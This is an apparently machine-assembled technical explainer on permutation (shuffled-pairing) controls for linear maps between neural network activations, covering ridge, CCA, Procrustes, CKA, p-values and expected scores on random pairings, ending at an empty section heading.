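# Shuffled-correspondence controls for linear alignments between neural networks

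## What is a linear alignment between two networks, and why can a good fit mislead?

A linear alignment is a linear map that predicts one neural network's internal activations from another's. Interpretability researchers fit such maps to find out whether separately trained networks represent the world in similar ways. They usually report how well the map predicts and treat a good fit as a sign of shared structure, but some scores are high even for networks with nothing in common. In a shuffled-correspondence control, which checks for this error, the researcher randomly re-pairs the two sets of activations, fits the map again and scores it as before.

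Suppose two language models read the same 10,000 sentences, which we call elements. For each sentence, a researcher records the activations at one layer of each model as a list of a few thousand numbers per model. The first model's lists form the rows of a matrix X, with n = 10,000 rows and p columns, and the second model's lists form the rows of a matrix Y, with n rows and q columns. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y come from the same sentence, and this row-by-row pairing is the correspondence. The columns have no such pairing, since neuron 7 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 7 in the other, and p and q may differ, so relating the two sets of activations requires a map.

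### The maps

Before applying the formulas below, the researcher centres X and Y by subtracting each column's mean over the training elements. After applying them, the researcher adds the target's mean back to the prediction.

**Least squares** takes the matrix W that minimises the total squared error ‖Y − XW‖²:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

W can be any linear map, so it can rotate the source, stretch some directions, shrink others and drop some altogether. It has p × q free parameters, about 16.8 million when both models are 4,096 wide.

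**Ridge regression** adds a penalty α‖W‖² to the error, which gives

W = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀY

Ridge regression lets the map change the same things as before but penalizes large coefficients, and as α grows the prediction shrinks towards the target's mean. Ridge is the usual choice for language models, whose layers are wide and whose columns are strongly correlated.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** treats the two networks symmetrically. It finds a direction u₁ in X and a direction v₁ in Y that maximize the correlation ρ₁ between Xu₁ and Yv₁. The next pair of directions gives ρ₂, with its values required to be uncorrelated with those of the first pair, and so on. CCA can stretch and mix the columns of X and Y freely, so the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists it as invariant to affine transformations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith,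 Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that a score with this invariance cannot distinguish networks that match only in their largest directions of variation from networks that match only in their smallest.

**Procrustes alignment** allows only a rotation or reflection R. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is USVᵀ, the best one is

R = UVᵀ

An orthogonal alignment preserves distances and angles between elements. When the widths differ, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) suggests padding the narrower matrix with zeros or reducing both to a common width. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the same UVᵀ formula to produce a rectangular matrix.

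A rotation cannot change scale, and scale differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension (within classes of text) of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Rotated LLaMA activations would be several hundred times too small for Gemma, and R² would be near zero however closely the shapes matched, so they used their Procrustes map only where length does not matter.

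**Whitened Procrustes** gets round the scale problem. It first rescales each set of activations so that the columns have unit variance and no correlation with one another, then finds the best rotation R between the rescaled sets, then restores the target's covariance. With Σ_X and Σ_Y for the two covariance matrices, the whole map is

P = Σ_X^(−1/2) R Σ_Y^(1/2)

*Two Stages of Folding* (2026), a study of protein-folding networks, gives the formula in this form. Its elements are pairs of residues (positions in the protein chain). Whitening needs an invertible covariance matrix, which requires either more elements than columns or some regularisation.

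Least squares, CCA and whitened Procrustes differ in how they treat the canonical correlations. Let Σ_XY be the covariance between the columns of X and those of Y, and decompose Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2) as UDVᵀ, so that the diagonal of D holds the canonical correlations. The least-squares map is Σ_X^(−1/2) UDVᵀ Σ_Y^(1/2). Keeping the k largest correlations in D and setting the rest to zero turns CCA into a predictor, and replacing D with the identity gives whitened Procrustes. Least squares therefore scales each shared direction by its correlation, while whitened Procrustes keeps every direction at full strength. For a single pair of coordinates with correlation ρ, the in-sample R² is ρ² under least squares and 2ρ − 1 under whitened Procrustes. At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.81 and 0.80, but at ρ = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.

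Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks without fitting a map between them. For each network, it computes the n × n matrix of similarities between elements, then measures how well the two matrices agree. Linear CKA equals ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) and ranges from 0 to 1. It still depends on the rows of X and Y being in matching order.

### Held-out R²

A researcher computes held-out R² on test elements, which played no part in the fitting:

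R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here yᵢ is the target network's true activation vector for test element i, ŷᵢ is the map's prediction, and ȳ is the mean of the true vectors over the test elements. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting ȳ for every element scores 0. A map that does worse than that gets a negative score, with no lower bound.

Some code uses the training mean in the denominator of R² instead of the test mean. Under a random split, the difference is small. Predicting the training mean for every element scores exactly 0 with the training mean in the denominator, and on average about −(1/n_train + 1/n_test) with the test mean, or −0.002 for 1,000 elements on each side. The difference is no longer small when the training and test elements come from different kinds of text. The sums also pool all q columns, so columns with a large variance dominate the score. Computing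 R² separately for each column and averaging can give quite a different number.

Kornblith and colleagues use an in-sample version of this score, which predicts X from Y and cannot fall below zero. Both versions depend on the direction of prediction. Williams and colleagues note this asymmetry in R², and it can be large. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a ridge map from LLaMA to Gemma reached a held-out R² of 0.70, while the reverse map reached 0.48.

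### Marginal statistics and joint structure

Take four elements and give each network a single neuron.

| Element | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Y, true pairing | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Y, after re-pairing | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

X has mean 2.5 and variance 1.25. Y has mean 25 and variance 125 in both of its rows, because re-pairing only reorders the same four numbers. These are marginal statistics, which can be computed from X alone or from Y alone. The covariance between X and Y is a joint statistic, so it depends on how their values are paired. Re-pairing reduces it from 12.5 to exactly 0, the least-squares slope from 10 to 0, and the in-sample R² from 1 to 0.

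The same thing happens with thousands of columns. Re-pairing moves whole rows, so it preserves the correlations among the columns of Y as well as their means and variances. It changes only one of the matrices in the formulas for the five maps and for CKA, XᵀY.

Networks can have similar marginal statistics, and that similarity is a real finding. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. They measured correlations between units within a network separately from correlations between units of different networks over the same images. Average activation varied considerably across units, but the distribution of these averages was almost identical across networks. Unlike the between-network correlations, these distributions can be compared without knowing which image produced which row. The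 between-network correlations were much less uniform. In the first layer, the best-matched units correlated at nearly 1 and the worst-matched at about 0.3.

### Two ways a fit can mislead

One reason a good fit can mislead is that the linear map may be too flexible. With 500 sentences and a layer 4,096 wide, least squares has more coefficients per target column than sentences to fit, so it can reproduce any Y exactly on the training elements, even a table of random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general result. If a similarity score ignores invertible linear changes to a representation, it gives the same value for every full-rank representation at least as wide as the number of elements, whatever the network has learned. Held-out scoring reveals the problem because the noise that the map fitted in training does not recur in new elements. In-sample R² and the canonical correlations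 lack this check, and width inflates them well before p reaches n.

Restricting the map to a rotation helps less than the word may suggest. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) ranks common measures by the freedom they allow, from one-to-one matching of neurons through Procrustes, which allows rotations, to linear regression. A rotation can't stretch or shrink the space, but in 4,096 dimensions it still has about 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as an unrestricted matrix.

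A score can also be high merely because the predictions match the target's mean or covariance. Suppose a researcher measures the target's total variation from zero instead of from its mean. In the toy example, predicting 25 for every element leaves a squared error of 500 out of a total of 3,000, so the "explained" share is 0.83 even though the prediction ignores X. Cosine similarity between predicted and true activations has the same weakness when the target network's activations share a large offset.

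A fit can also mislead, more subtly, by matching the target's covariance. Whitened Procrustes, fitted to the re-paired toy data, predicts 10, 20, 30 and 40, either in that order or in reverse, since both fit equally well. The predictions have the same mean (25) and variance (125) as the target, but every one is wrong. If the predicted and true activations were plotted as two clouds of points, they would overlap perfectly. Held-out R² would be negative and reveal the failure, but any comparison of the clouds would miss it. *Two Stages of Folding* mentions both dangers together as "model-specific artifacts (marginal statistics, dimensionality)".

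### What rests on these maps

Much recent argument about neural networks depends on linear fits, including the argument that models converge. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that large models approach a common representation of the world even when their architectures and types of data differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proposes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which is a strong form of the claim because a rotation can do little to correct a mismatch.

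Linear alignments also have a practical use, since they can in principle transfer probes and steering vectors between models. A probe is a direction in activation space that reveals whether a concept is present, and a steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change a model's behaviour. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports such transfers between models of different sizes within a family, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) covers steering a large model with vectors from a small one. The second paper maps a steering vector v to Av + p, where p is the map's offset. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel, as Sadeghi and Becker show in their derivation. Keeping it adds the same p to every transferred vector, regardless of what the vector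 meant in the source model.

Sadeghi and Becker also give the clearest evidence that a map's fit can be a poor guide to its usefulness. They fitted ridge maps between three models on 12,800 neutral texts. The maps reached an R² of 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text, but only 0.13 to 0.47 on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, the concepts they were studying. Probes transferred through the maps nevertheless kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes, and steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect. The forward map from Gemma to Qwen had an R² of 0.13 on the truthfulness texts, yet the steering direction it carried worked 69% as well as Qwen's own. A middling R² may therefore be enough to transfer the one direction that matters. R² may also be high because the map fits large directions that have nothing to do with the concept.

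In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) went further and used one language model to turn another's activations into text. They used ridge regression to map the source model's final hidden states into the target's space, then fed the result to the target's frozen output head, the last matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token (a word or part of a word). Because models split text into tokens differently, Gorbett and Jana had to construct the correspondence by pairing each token with the other model's token that ends at the same character, or at the next possible one.

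They tested the maps on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options. Guessing gives 25%, the equivalent here of predicting the mean. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through the head of Llama-3-8B. In the other direction Llama fell from 58% to 48%, though a later experiment in the same paper has it at 58%. With 100 questions the sampling error is about five points, so the 68% is well above chance, but the finer comparisons are unreliable. The smallest source model, with 270 million parameters, scored 22% by itself and 20% and 21% through larger models' heads. These scores are all near chance, so they provide no evidence about alignment.

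The depth at which the map works is more informative. The mapped activations produced 0% accuracy at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, and succeeded only at the last one or two layers. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the generated text was also strongly correlated with the share of tokens on which the two tokenizers agreed (r = 0.898). The paper concludes that the compatibility belongs to the output space and is not evidence of shared reasoning. That seems right, because both models learned to predict the next token of similar text, and their activations near the output have to encode that prediction.

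I doubt their supporting claim that the intermediate layers fit the training pairs to machine precision and still decode to nothing, which would be a clear example of a misleading fit. A linear map between layers roughly 4,000 wide cannot fit about 1.55 million token pairs exactly unless the activations are already almost perfectly linearly related. The residual of around 10⁻¹² is more likely the equation solver's numerical error than the error of the fit. We therefore don't know how good the fit was at the middle depths, where decoding failed.

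Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between embedding models on generic text, Wikipedia and film reviews, and tested them on other tasks. Classification accuracy on news topics was 71–86%, compared with 92–93% for a classifier using the target model's own embeddings. On question types, it was 58–66%, compared with 95–97%. They describe the relation between the two spaces as largely task-independent, which fits the news result better than the question-type result. They also shuffled one model's embeddings to get a random baseline for a separate similarity score, SVCCA (CCA on the leading principal components). Shuffling the token pairs in the same way and refitting the affine map would show how much of Qwen's 68% through Llama's head depends on the pairing.

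## How is the control carried out?

The control repeats an alignment study from start to finish on wrongly paired data. For a map from X to Y scored by held-out R², the steps are:

1. Split the elements into a training set and a test set, and keep this split throughout.
2. Fit the map on the true training pairs and record its score on the test set, s_obs.
3. Permute the rows of Y at random, once within the training set and once within the test set. Leave X as it is.
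4. Refit every part of the pipeline that uses X and Y together: the map itself, the ridge penalty, the number of components kept, and the choice of layer if the study searches for the best one.
5. Score the new map on the re-paired test set with the same formula.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 K times with fresh permutations, which gives K shuffled scores.
7. Compare s_obs with the shuffled scores.

Permuting within each set, rather than across all n rows, preserves the marginal statistics of both sets exactly. Quantities that depend on X or Y alone, such as a whitening matrix or principal components, stay the same, so the researcher can reuse them. This makes the control fast for ridge regression, because the slow step, inverting XᵀX + αI, doesn't involve Y. Each shuffle needs only a new XᵀY and a matrix multiplication.

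If a study compares many layers, it should apply the same permutation to every layer of the second network. This breaks the link between the two networks but preserves the links between layers of the same network. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shuffles this way 500 times for each pair of models and recomputes the scores of all layer pairs each time.

### Why the fit has to be repeated

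In the earlier example of 500 sentences and a layer 4,096 wide, least squares fits even pure noise exactly, with an in-sample R² of 1. If the researcher shuffles the rows of Y and refits the map, it fits the re-paired noise exactly too, so there is no gap between the real and shuffled scores. If the researcher shuffles the rows but keeps the original map, the score drops to about −1, because each prediction equals the activations of some other sentence. That drop looks like strong evidence of shared structure even though the data are noise, and every further shuffle would seem to support the same conclusion.

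Held-out scoring prevents this error, but the ridge penalty still needs to be selected again for the shuffled pairs. Cross-validation on the true pairs may select a small penalty because there is a real relation to fit. With that same penalty, a map trained on shuffled pairs fits a lot of noise and can score well below zero on the test set. Rerunning cross-validation on the shuffled pairs would select a very large penalty and bring the shuffled score close to zero. Keeping the small penalty therefore exaggerates the gap between true and shuffled scores.

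When a study reports only its best results, the control should select its best results in the same way. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) uses linear regression within a single model to predict the activations of an answer from those of the question. It averages the three highest R² values across all layers and 30 components. For its control, it shuffles the answers, reruns the regressions and again averages the three highest values. The average is close to 0 for the shuffled answers and close to 1 for the correct ones. A control that used an arbitrary layer would have compared the best of many scores for the correct answers with an ordinary score for the shuffled ones.

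Some similarity scores require no fitting, so one kind of shuffle is enough. For example, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) directly compares which sentences lie near one another in two sets of activations, and the similarity falls to about 0 when the indices are misaligned.

### Four variants

With a fitted map, a researcher can shuffle at different points, and each choice answers a different question.

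| What is shuffled | Fitted on | Scored on | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs only | random pairs | true pairs | How well does the method predict if it never sees a correct pair? |
| Test pairs only | true pairs | mismatched pairs | Does the finished map's score depend on which element it is predicting? |
| Both | random pairs | mismatched pairs | What does the whole procedure score when the pairing carries no information? |
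| Outputs of the finished map | true pairs | another element's output | Does a later stage need the output for this particular element? |

The algorithm above shuffles both the training and test pairs. For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, shuffling only the training pairs gives the same average score, since a map trained on random pairs is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. But the spread of the scores can differ because true test pairs are still related to each other.

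A training-only shuffle is the natural choice when the evaluation does not involve pairs. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) fine-tunes language models to remove information that predicts brain scans, then studies what else the models lose. Fine-tuning alone could cause damage, so the study also trains a control model the same way but with the order of the scans permuted. Any difference between the two models must then come from the correspondence between text and scans.

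The test-only shuffle needs no refitting, but its scores are hard to interpret as a baseline. In the toy example with Y = 10X, the map keeps predicting 10, 20, 30 and 40 while the true values become 20, 40, 10 and 30. Its R² is −1, whereas a refitted map predicts the mean and scores 0. The more widely a map's predictions spread around the mean, the lower it scores on mismatched pairs, so subtracting this score from the true one would reward the map twice. The test-only shuffle can, however, give a valid p-value for a map fitted on separate data, because if the networks are unrelated, the true test pairs are no more likely to score well than the mismatched ones.

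Shuffling the finished map's outputs is the same as a test-only shuffle when the score compares predictions and targets row by row. It is a separate check when another component takes the outputs as input. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) illustrates the method, though it does not map between networks. It decodes tokens from a model's hidden activations and gives them to a second language model, the judge, which scored up to 92.4% on 330 two-fact questions. When given tokens decoded from a different question in the same task, the judge scored at most 0.6%, so its correct answers depended on having the right question's tokens. In Gorbett and Jana's experiment, Qwen answered exam questions through Llama's output head. The equivalent control would be to give the head the mapped activations of a different question. This would show whether the head uses the activations, but not whether the map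 needed correct token pairs.

All these shuffles preserve the means. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) corrects a model's activations for Arabic claims with a shift and a rotation, so that a read-out for truth that works in English also works in Arabic. It attributes 43% of the resulting gain to the shift and 74% to the rotation, with some overlap. The shift depends only on the average activations in each language, so scrambling the pairs doesn't change it. A map fitted to scrambled pairs can therefore keep part of the gain without the control being faulty.

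### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The control tests the null hypothesis that X and Y have no relation beyond their marginal statistics. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it in this way and state the assumption that makes it testable. Under the null, the data must have the same probability distribution after any permutation π of the rows of Y:

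P(X, Y) = P(X, π(Y))

The p-value is reliable only if the pairings are exchangeable, meaning that if the networks were unrelated, the observed pairing would be no more likely than any other the shuffle could produce. This condition can fail, for example when the elements are consecutive tokens from the same documents.

Given exchangeability, the observed score is simply one of K + 1 scores, and under the null it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The p-value is therefore

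p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s_obs) / (K + 1)

With K = 200, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which occurs when no shuffled score reaches the observed one. So reporting "p < 0.001" from 200 shuffles is a mistake. For scores where lower is better, such as the Procrustes error, the researcher counts the shuffled scores that are at least as low as the observed one.

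Without the two ones in the formula, the p-value is zero whenever no shuffle reaches s_obs. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this matters when there are many tests. If a geneticist runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has any effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero stays below any threshold.

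*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the ones is exact if the shuffles are all distinct and none reproduces the original pairing. In practice, researchers draw each shuffle independently, so repeats are possible. Phipson and Smyth show that this makes the formula slightly too cautious. With thousands of elements, repeats almost never occur, so the difference is negligible.

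The number of shuffles, K, should be chosen based on the number of comparisons. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which compares representations of text and video, makes 32 comparisons with 1,000 shuffles each, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/1001. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, would require p below 0.0016, which is possible with 1,000 shuffles but not with 200. Testing every pair of layers from two 32-layer networks would involve 1,024 comparisons and, under the same correction, require more than 20,000 shuffles per comparison.

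A p-value does not measure the strength or form of a relation. Josse and Holmes (2014), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, illustrate both limits by simulating two tables that describe the same 43 elements, one with 68 columns and the other with 356. They used the RV coefficient, which has the same formula as linear CKA. When only three columns of the first table depended linearly on the second, the median p-value was 0.046, although the bias-corrected coefficient was only 0.014. When all 68 columns depended on the second table through the logarithm of a square, the median p-value was about 0.45. Shuffling destroys every kind of relation between X and Y, but a linear score can detect only the loss of a linear relation.

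### What a single shuffle can tell

Many papers report only one shuffled score. By the formula above, one shuffle cannot give a p-value below 1/2. It also does not show how much shuffled scores vary, so readers cannot tell whether chance could explain the gap between a true score of 0.05 and a shuffled score of 0.02.

A single shuffle is still useful when the gap between the true and shuffled R² is large and the test set has thousands of independent elements. If the true R² is 0.70 and the shuffled R² is 0.00, a hundred more shuffles are unlikely to change the conclusion. One shuffle can also reveal a bug. For example, a held-out R² of 0.4 on random pairs would suggest that the code failed to break the pairing or that it measures variation from zero instead of from the mean.

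A single shuffle distorts a result less when the researcher averages many results. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) subtracts a shuffled baseline to measure how the influence of earlier text fades with distance. It originally used one shuffle for each measurement and later repeated the analysis with the average of 20. The main result, an exponent averaged over many corpora, was 1.04 both times. Results for individual corpora changed much more. The r² of the fitted curve rose from 0.66 to 0.97 for a collection of German talks and from 0.55 to 0.97 for Finnish literature. Similarly, one shuffle per pair may be enough for an average over dozens of model pairs, but a claim about a particular pair or layer needs more. Extra shuffles take little compute for most linear maps, so there is rarely a good reason to use only one.

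### Where the idea comes from

Ronald Fisher introduced the logic in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), using the example of a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. She received eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and had to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser would get them all right with probability 1/70, or 1.4%. Fisher's calculation re-pairs the true labels with her answers in every possible way. It refits nothing, because her answers stay fixed, so it is a precursor of the test-only shuffle.

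Fisher randomised the order of the cups himself, which guaranteed that every order was equally likely. When researchers compare networks, nobody randomly assigns sentences to rows of activations, so researchers must defend the assumption of exchangeability. Fisher also considered every possible arrangement, which is infeasible with 10,000 elements. Phipson and Smyth credit Meyer Dwass (1957) with first examining a random subset of permutations instead.

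Nathan Mantel (1967) extended the approach to two matrices. According to Josse and Holmes, epidemiologists wanted to know whether cases of diseases such as leukaemia that were close together in time were also close together in space. Mantel correlated a matrix of the distances between cases in time with a matrix of their distances in space. His test shuffles the cases in one matrix, moving each case's row and column together, and recomputes the correlation without fitting anything. CKA also compares two matrices of pairwise values and can use the same shuffle.

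The shuffle must move whole rows and columns, not individual distances. There are about 3.6 million ways to reorder ten cases but vastly more ways to reorder the 45 distances between them, and most reorderings of the distances produce tables that no set of ten cases could have. Josse and Holmes warn against confusing the two kinds of reordering. Their warning also applies to *Two Stages of Folding*, where each element is a pair of residues and two pairs can share a residue.

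Ecologists developed the closest predecessor of this control, a permutation test for Procrustes fits. Donald Jackson proposed it in 1995, and Pedro Peres-Neto and Jackson developed it further in 2001. The test compares two tables with matching rows. For example, one might list the species found at each site and the other the environmental conditions there. The test shuffles the rows of one table and finds the best rotation again after every shuffle. Its score is the Procrustes coefficient, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖, where X and Y are the centred tables. The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one table can be rotated or reflected, and rescaled, to match the other exactly.

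Researchers who study anatomical shapes use the same coefficient, and Josse and Holmes illustrate it with data on macaque growth. The elements are 72 landmarks, which are identifiable points on the animal's face and skull. X holds their coordinates at 0.9 years of age, and Y holds their coordinates at 5.77 years. Centring both shapes and rotating one onto the other gives a coefficient of 0.984. To build the null distribution, the test re-pairs the landmarks at random, so that a point on the jaw might correspond to a point on the brow, and finds the best rotation for each new pairing.

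The observed coefficient of 0.984 is far above the shuffled coefficients. Josse and Holmes describe the p-value as very small without giving a number, but the gap can be bounded. The average coefficient over random pairings cannot exceed √(d/(n − 1)), where n is the number of landmarks and d is the number of coordinates per landmark. For 72 landmarks, this bound is 0.17 with two coordinates and 0.21 with three.

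The p-value makes the result look more impressive than it is. The null hypothesis is that a landmark on the young animal is no more related to the same landmark on the adult than to any other, and anatomists would already reject that. Neighbouring landmarks also grow together, so they are probably not exchangeable. The coefficient is more informative because it shows how little the shape changes apart from position, rotation and size.

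The number of elements matters a great deal. *Fair Fact-Checking* includes a toy example with four claims, two true and two false. In each language, their activations form the corners of a rectangle. A rotation carries the Arabic corners exactly onto the English ones, so the coefficient is 1, higher than the macaque's. Four claims have only 24 possible pairings, so one can check them all. Four pairings give a coefficient of 1, eight give 0.8, eight give 0.4 and four give 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. Three wrong pairings fit perfectly because a rectangle can be flipped or turned onto itself, and two of these pairings match the true claims with the false ones.

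Chemists who predict a compound's activity from its molecular structure call their version of the control y-randomisation. They shuffle the measured activities across compounds and refit the model. Careful chemists also select the molecular descriptors again after shuffling, since choosing a handful from hundreds can produce a good fit by chance. Repeating the choice of layer or penalty on the shuffled data serves the same purpose in an alignment study.

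A precursor within interpretability research is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, used that tag for every occurrence of the word, and retrained the probes from scratch. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words.

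The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. The first gave slightly better accuracy on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap in accuracy between real and random tags was larger in the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give better accuracy because word identity is easier to read from it.

A control task differs from a shuffle because each word keeps its random tag, so a probe that learns the tag in training can use it again in testing. If Hewitt and Liang had shuffled tags freely across all the words in the text, no probe could have predicted them on new sentences, and the accuracy would have revealed nothing about memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed tags make the task unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. It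 also points out that the best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unseen words. Researchers still use the method, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) does for part-of-speech tagging. For a map between networks, the analogous worry is that both networks may encode little more than which word is present. An ordinary shuffle cannot detect this, because it destroys the match between words along with everything else.

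## What score should each fitting method give when the pairing is random?

When the pairing is random, there is no relationship to learn, but the expected score is not always 0. Some methods should score about −0.1, and others −1 or lower. Without knowing the expected value, a researcher can mistake an ordinary result for evidence of quality, or a bug for a discovery. The expected values below come from algebra, not experiments. They assume that X and Y are centred and independent, and they refer to held-out R² unless labelled in-sample.

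### Why the score is usually below zero

Take a map whose predictions have the same mean as the target. Its average squared error is the target's variance plus the predictions' variance, minus twice the covariance between the two, with each term summed over the target's columns. Dividing by the target's total variance gives

R² = 2k − v

Here v is the variance of the predictions and k is their covariance with the target, both as fractions of the target's total variance. Under random pairing k averages zero, because a prediction made for one sentence carries no information about the activations of another. That leaves

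expected shuffled R² = −v

So each method's expected score depends only on v, which measures how widely its predictions spread around the mean. The expected score is 0 if the predictions all equal the mean, −1 if they spread as widely as the target, and below −1 if they spread more widely.

### Least squares

When the pairing is random, the expected in-sample R² of least squares is p/(n − 1), where n is the number of rows and p is the number of columns in X. After centring, the columns of X and Y lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and least squares projects each column of Y onto the p dimensions spanned by X. R² is the fraction of squared length that this projection keeps. Averaged over all permutations, a shuffled column has an equal share of its squared length in each of the n − 1 dimensions, so the projection keeps p/(n − 1) of it. The result is exact for any Y and for any X whose p centred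 columns are linearly independent.

*ExplainIt!* (2019), a paper on tracing faults in computer systems from time series, points out that the in-sample score has a beta distribution when the data are normally distributed. With 1,000 elements and 500 columns, that distribution has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so an unrelated X would "explain" about half the variance nearly every time. In the paper's simulation of 100 unrelated datasets of that size, ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty gave scores close to 0.

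On new elements, the coefficients fitted to random pairs only add noise to the predictions. For normally distributed X, the variance of that noise is about p/(n − p − 1) of the target's variance, so the expected held-out R² is

−p/(n − p − 1)

With p = 1,000 columns, the in-sample score is 0.50 at n = 2,000 and 0.10 at n = 10,000, while the held-out score is −1.00 and −0.11. At n = 1,100 the held-out score is about −10, because some directions of X barely vary in the training set and least squares gives them very large coefficients.

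*Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at the other extreme, although it used probes rather than maps between networks. The researchers trained a generative model on molecules written as strings, then used linear probes to predict chemical properties from its internal code of 256 numbers. The main model's probes averaged a test R² of 0.70 over 15 properties. When the researchers permuted the training labels and refitted the probes, test R² fell to about zero, with some values slightly negative.

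Least squares should give that result, since the formula predicts −0.0004 for 635,522 training molecules and 256 columns. The test labels were still correctly paired, so a random probe could also agree or disagree with the real relation by chance. For a property with a true R² of 0.8, chance shifts the score by about ±0.002, which is more than the expected deficit, so small scores of either sign are unremarkable.

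### Ridge regression

A ridge penalty shrinks the noise. When n is much larger than p, the predictions' share of the variance is roughly

v ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ [λⱼ / (λⱼ + α/n)]²

where λⱼ is the variance of X along its j-th principal component. This falls from p/n with no penalty towards 0 as α grows. It never becomes negative, so no choice of penalty can give ridge a positive expected score on random pairs.

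Cross-validation on shuffled pairs brings the score close to 0 only if the list of penalties includes large enough values. Suppose X has 1,000 uncorrelated columns of unit variance, there are 10,000 training elements, and the largest penalty α in the list is 1,000. The ridge formula divides α by n, so this penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 9%, and the expected score improves from −0.11 to −0.09. In code that minimises the mean squared error instead of the sum, the same penalty would shrink the predictions almost to nothing. A shuffled ridge score of −0.09 may therefore reflect the software's convention for α.

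### Procrustes and CCA

Whitened Procrustes gives its predictions the target's covariance, so it cannot shrink them. With v = 1, the formula becomes

R² = 2c − 1

where c is the correlation between prediction and target in each column, averaged with weights proportional to the columns' variances. Random pairing gives c = 0 and a score of −1, which is close to what *Two Stages of Folding* reports for the method. A random rotation in place of the fitted one would also score −1.

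An R² of 0 from whitened Procrustes requires c = 0.5, which is a substantial relation, so it means something quite different from an R² of 0 from ridge. Multiplying the predictions by c changes the score from 2c − 1 to c², a gain of (1 − c)². At c = 0.5, this raises the score from 0 to 0.25. A negative score from whitened Procrustes on true pairs is therefore compatible with a real relation between the networks.

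The expected score of −1 holds when the source has at least as many columns as the target and n is much larger than p. If the source is narrower, its predictions cover only p of the target's q whitened dimensions, and the expected score is about −p/q. If n is not much larger than p, whitening, like least squares, magnifies directions that varied little by chance in the training data, so its predictions on new elements have about n/(n − p − 1) times the target's variance. With 1,000 columns in both networks and no regularisation of the covariance matrices, the expected score is −2.0 at n = 2,000 and −1.1 at n = 10,000.

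Unwhitened Procrustes keeps the source's variance instead of taking on the target's. Its expected score, when the target is at least as wide as the source, is

−tr(Σ_X) / tr(Σ_Y)

so it depends on the direction of the map. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the variance per dimension was roughly 500,000 times larger in Gemma than in LLaMA. If the two layers were equally wide, rotating shuffled LLaMA activations into Gemma would score almost exactly 0, and rotating Gemma's into LLaMA would score around −500,000. Neither number says anything about shared structure.

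Adding a fitted scale factor solves most of this problem, because random pairs have little covariance and so the best scale is small. The scale is not exactly zero, because the rotation has already been fitted to whatever chance agreement the training pairs contain. For two networks with 1,000 uncorrelated columns of equal variance, the expected score is about −0.07 at n = 10,000 and −0.3 at n = 2,000.

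The expected score for CCA depends on how the researcher turns it into a predictor. Scaling each shared direction by its canonical correlation gives a truncated version of least squares, and the score lies between 0 and the least-squares value. Mapping the shared directions without this scaling gives a truncated version of whitened Procrustes, and the score is about the negative of the share of the target's variance that those directions reproduce. Researchers who report a shuffled score for "CCA" therefore need to say which predictor they used.

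### Test-only shuffles

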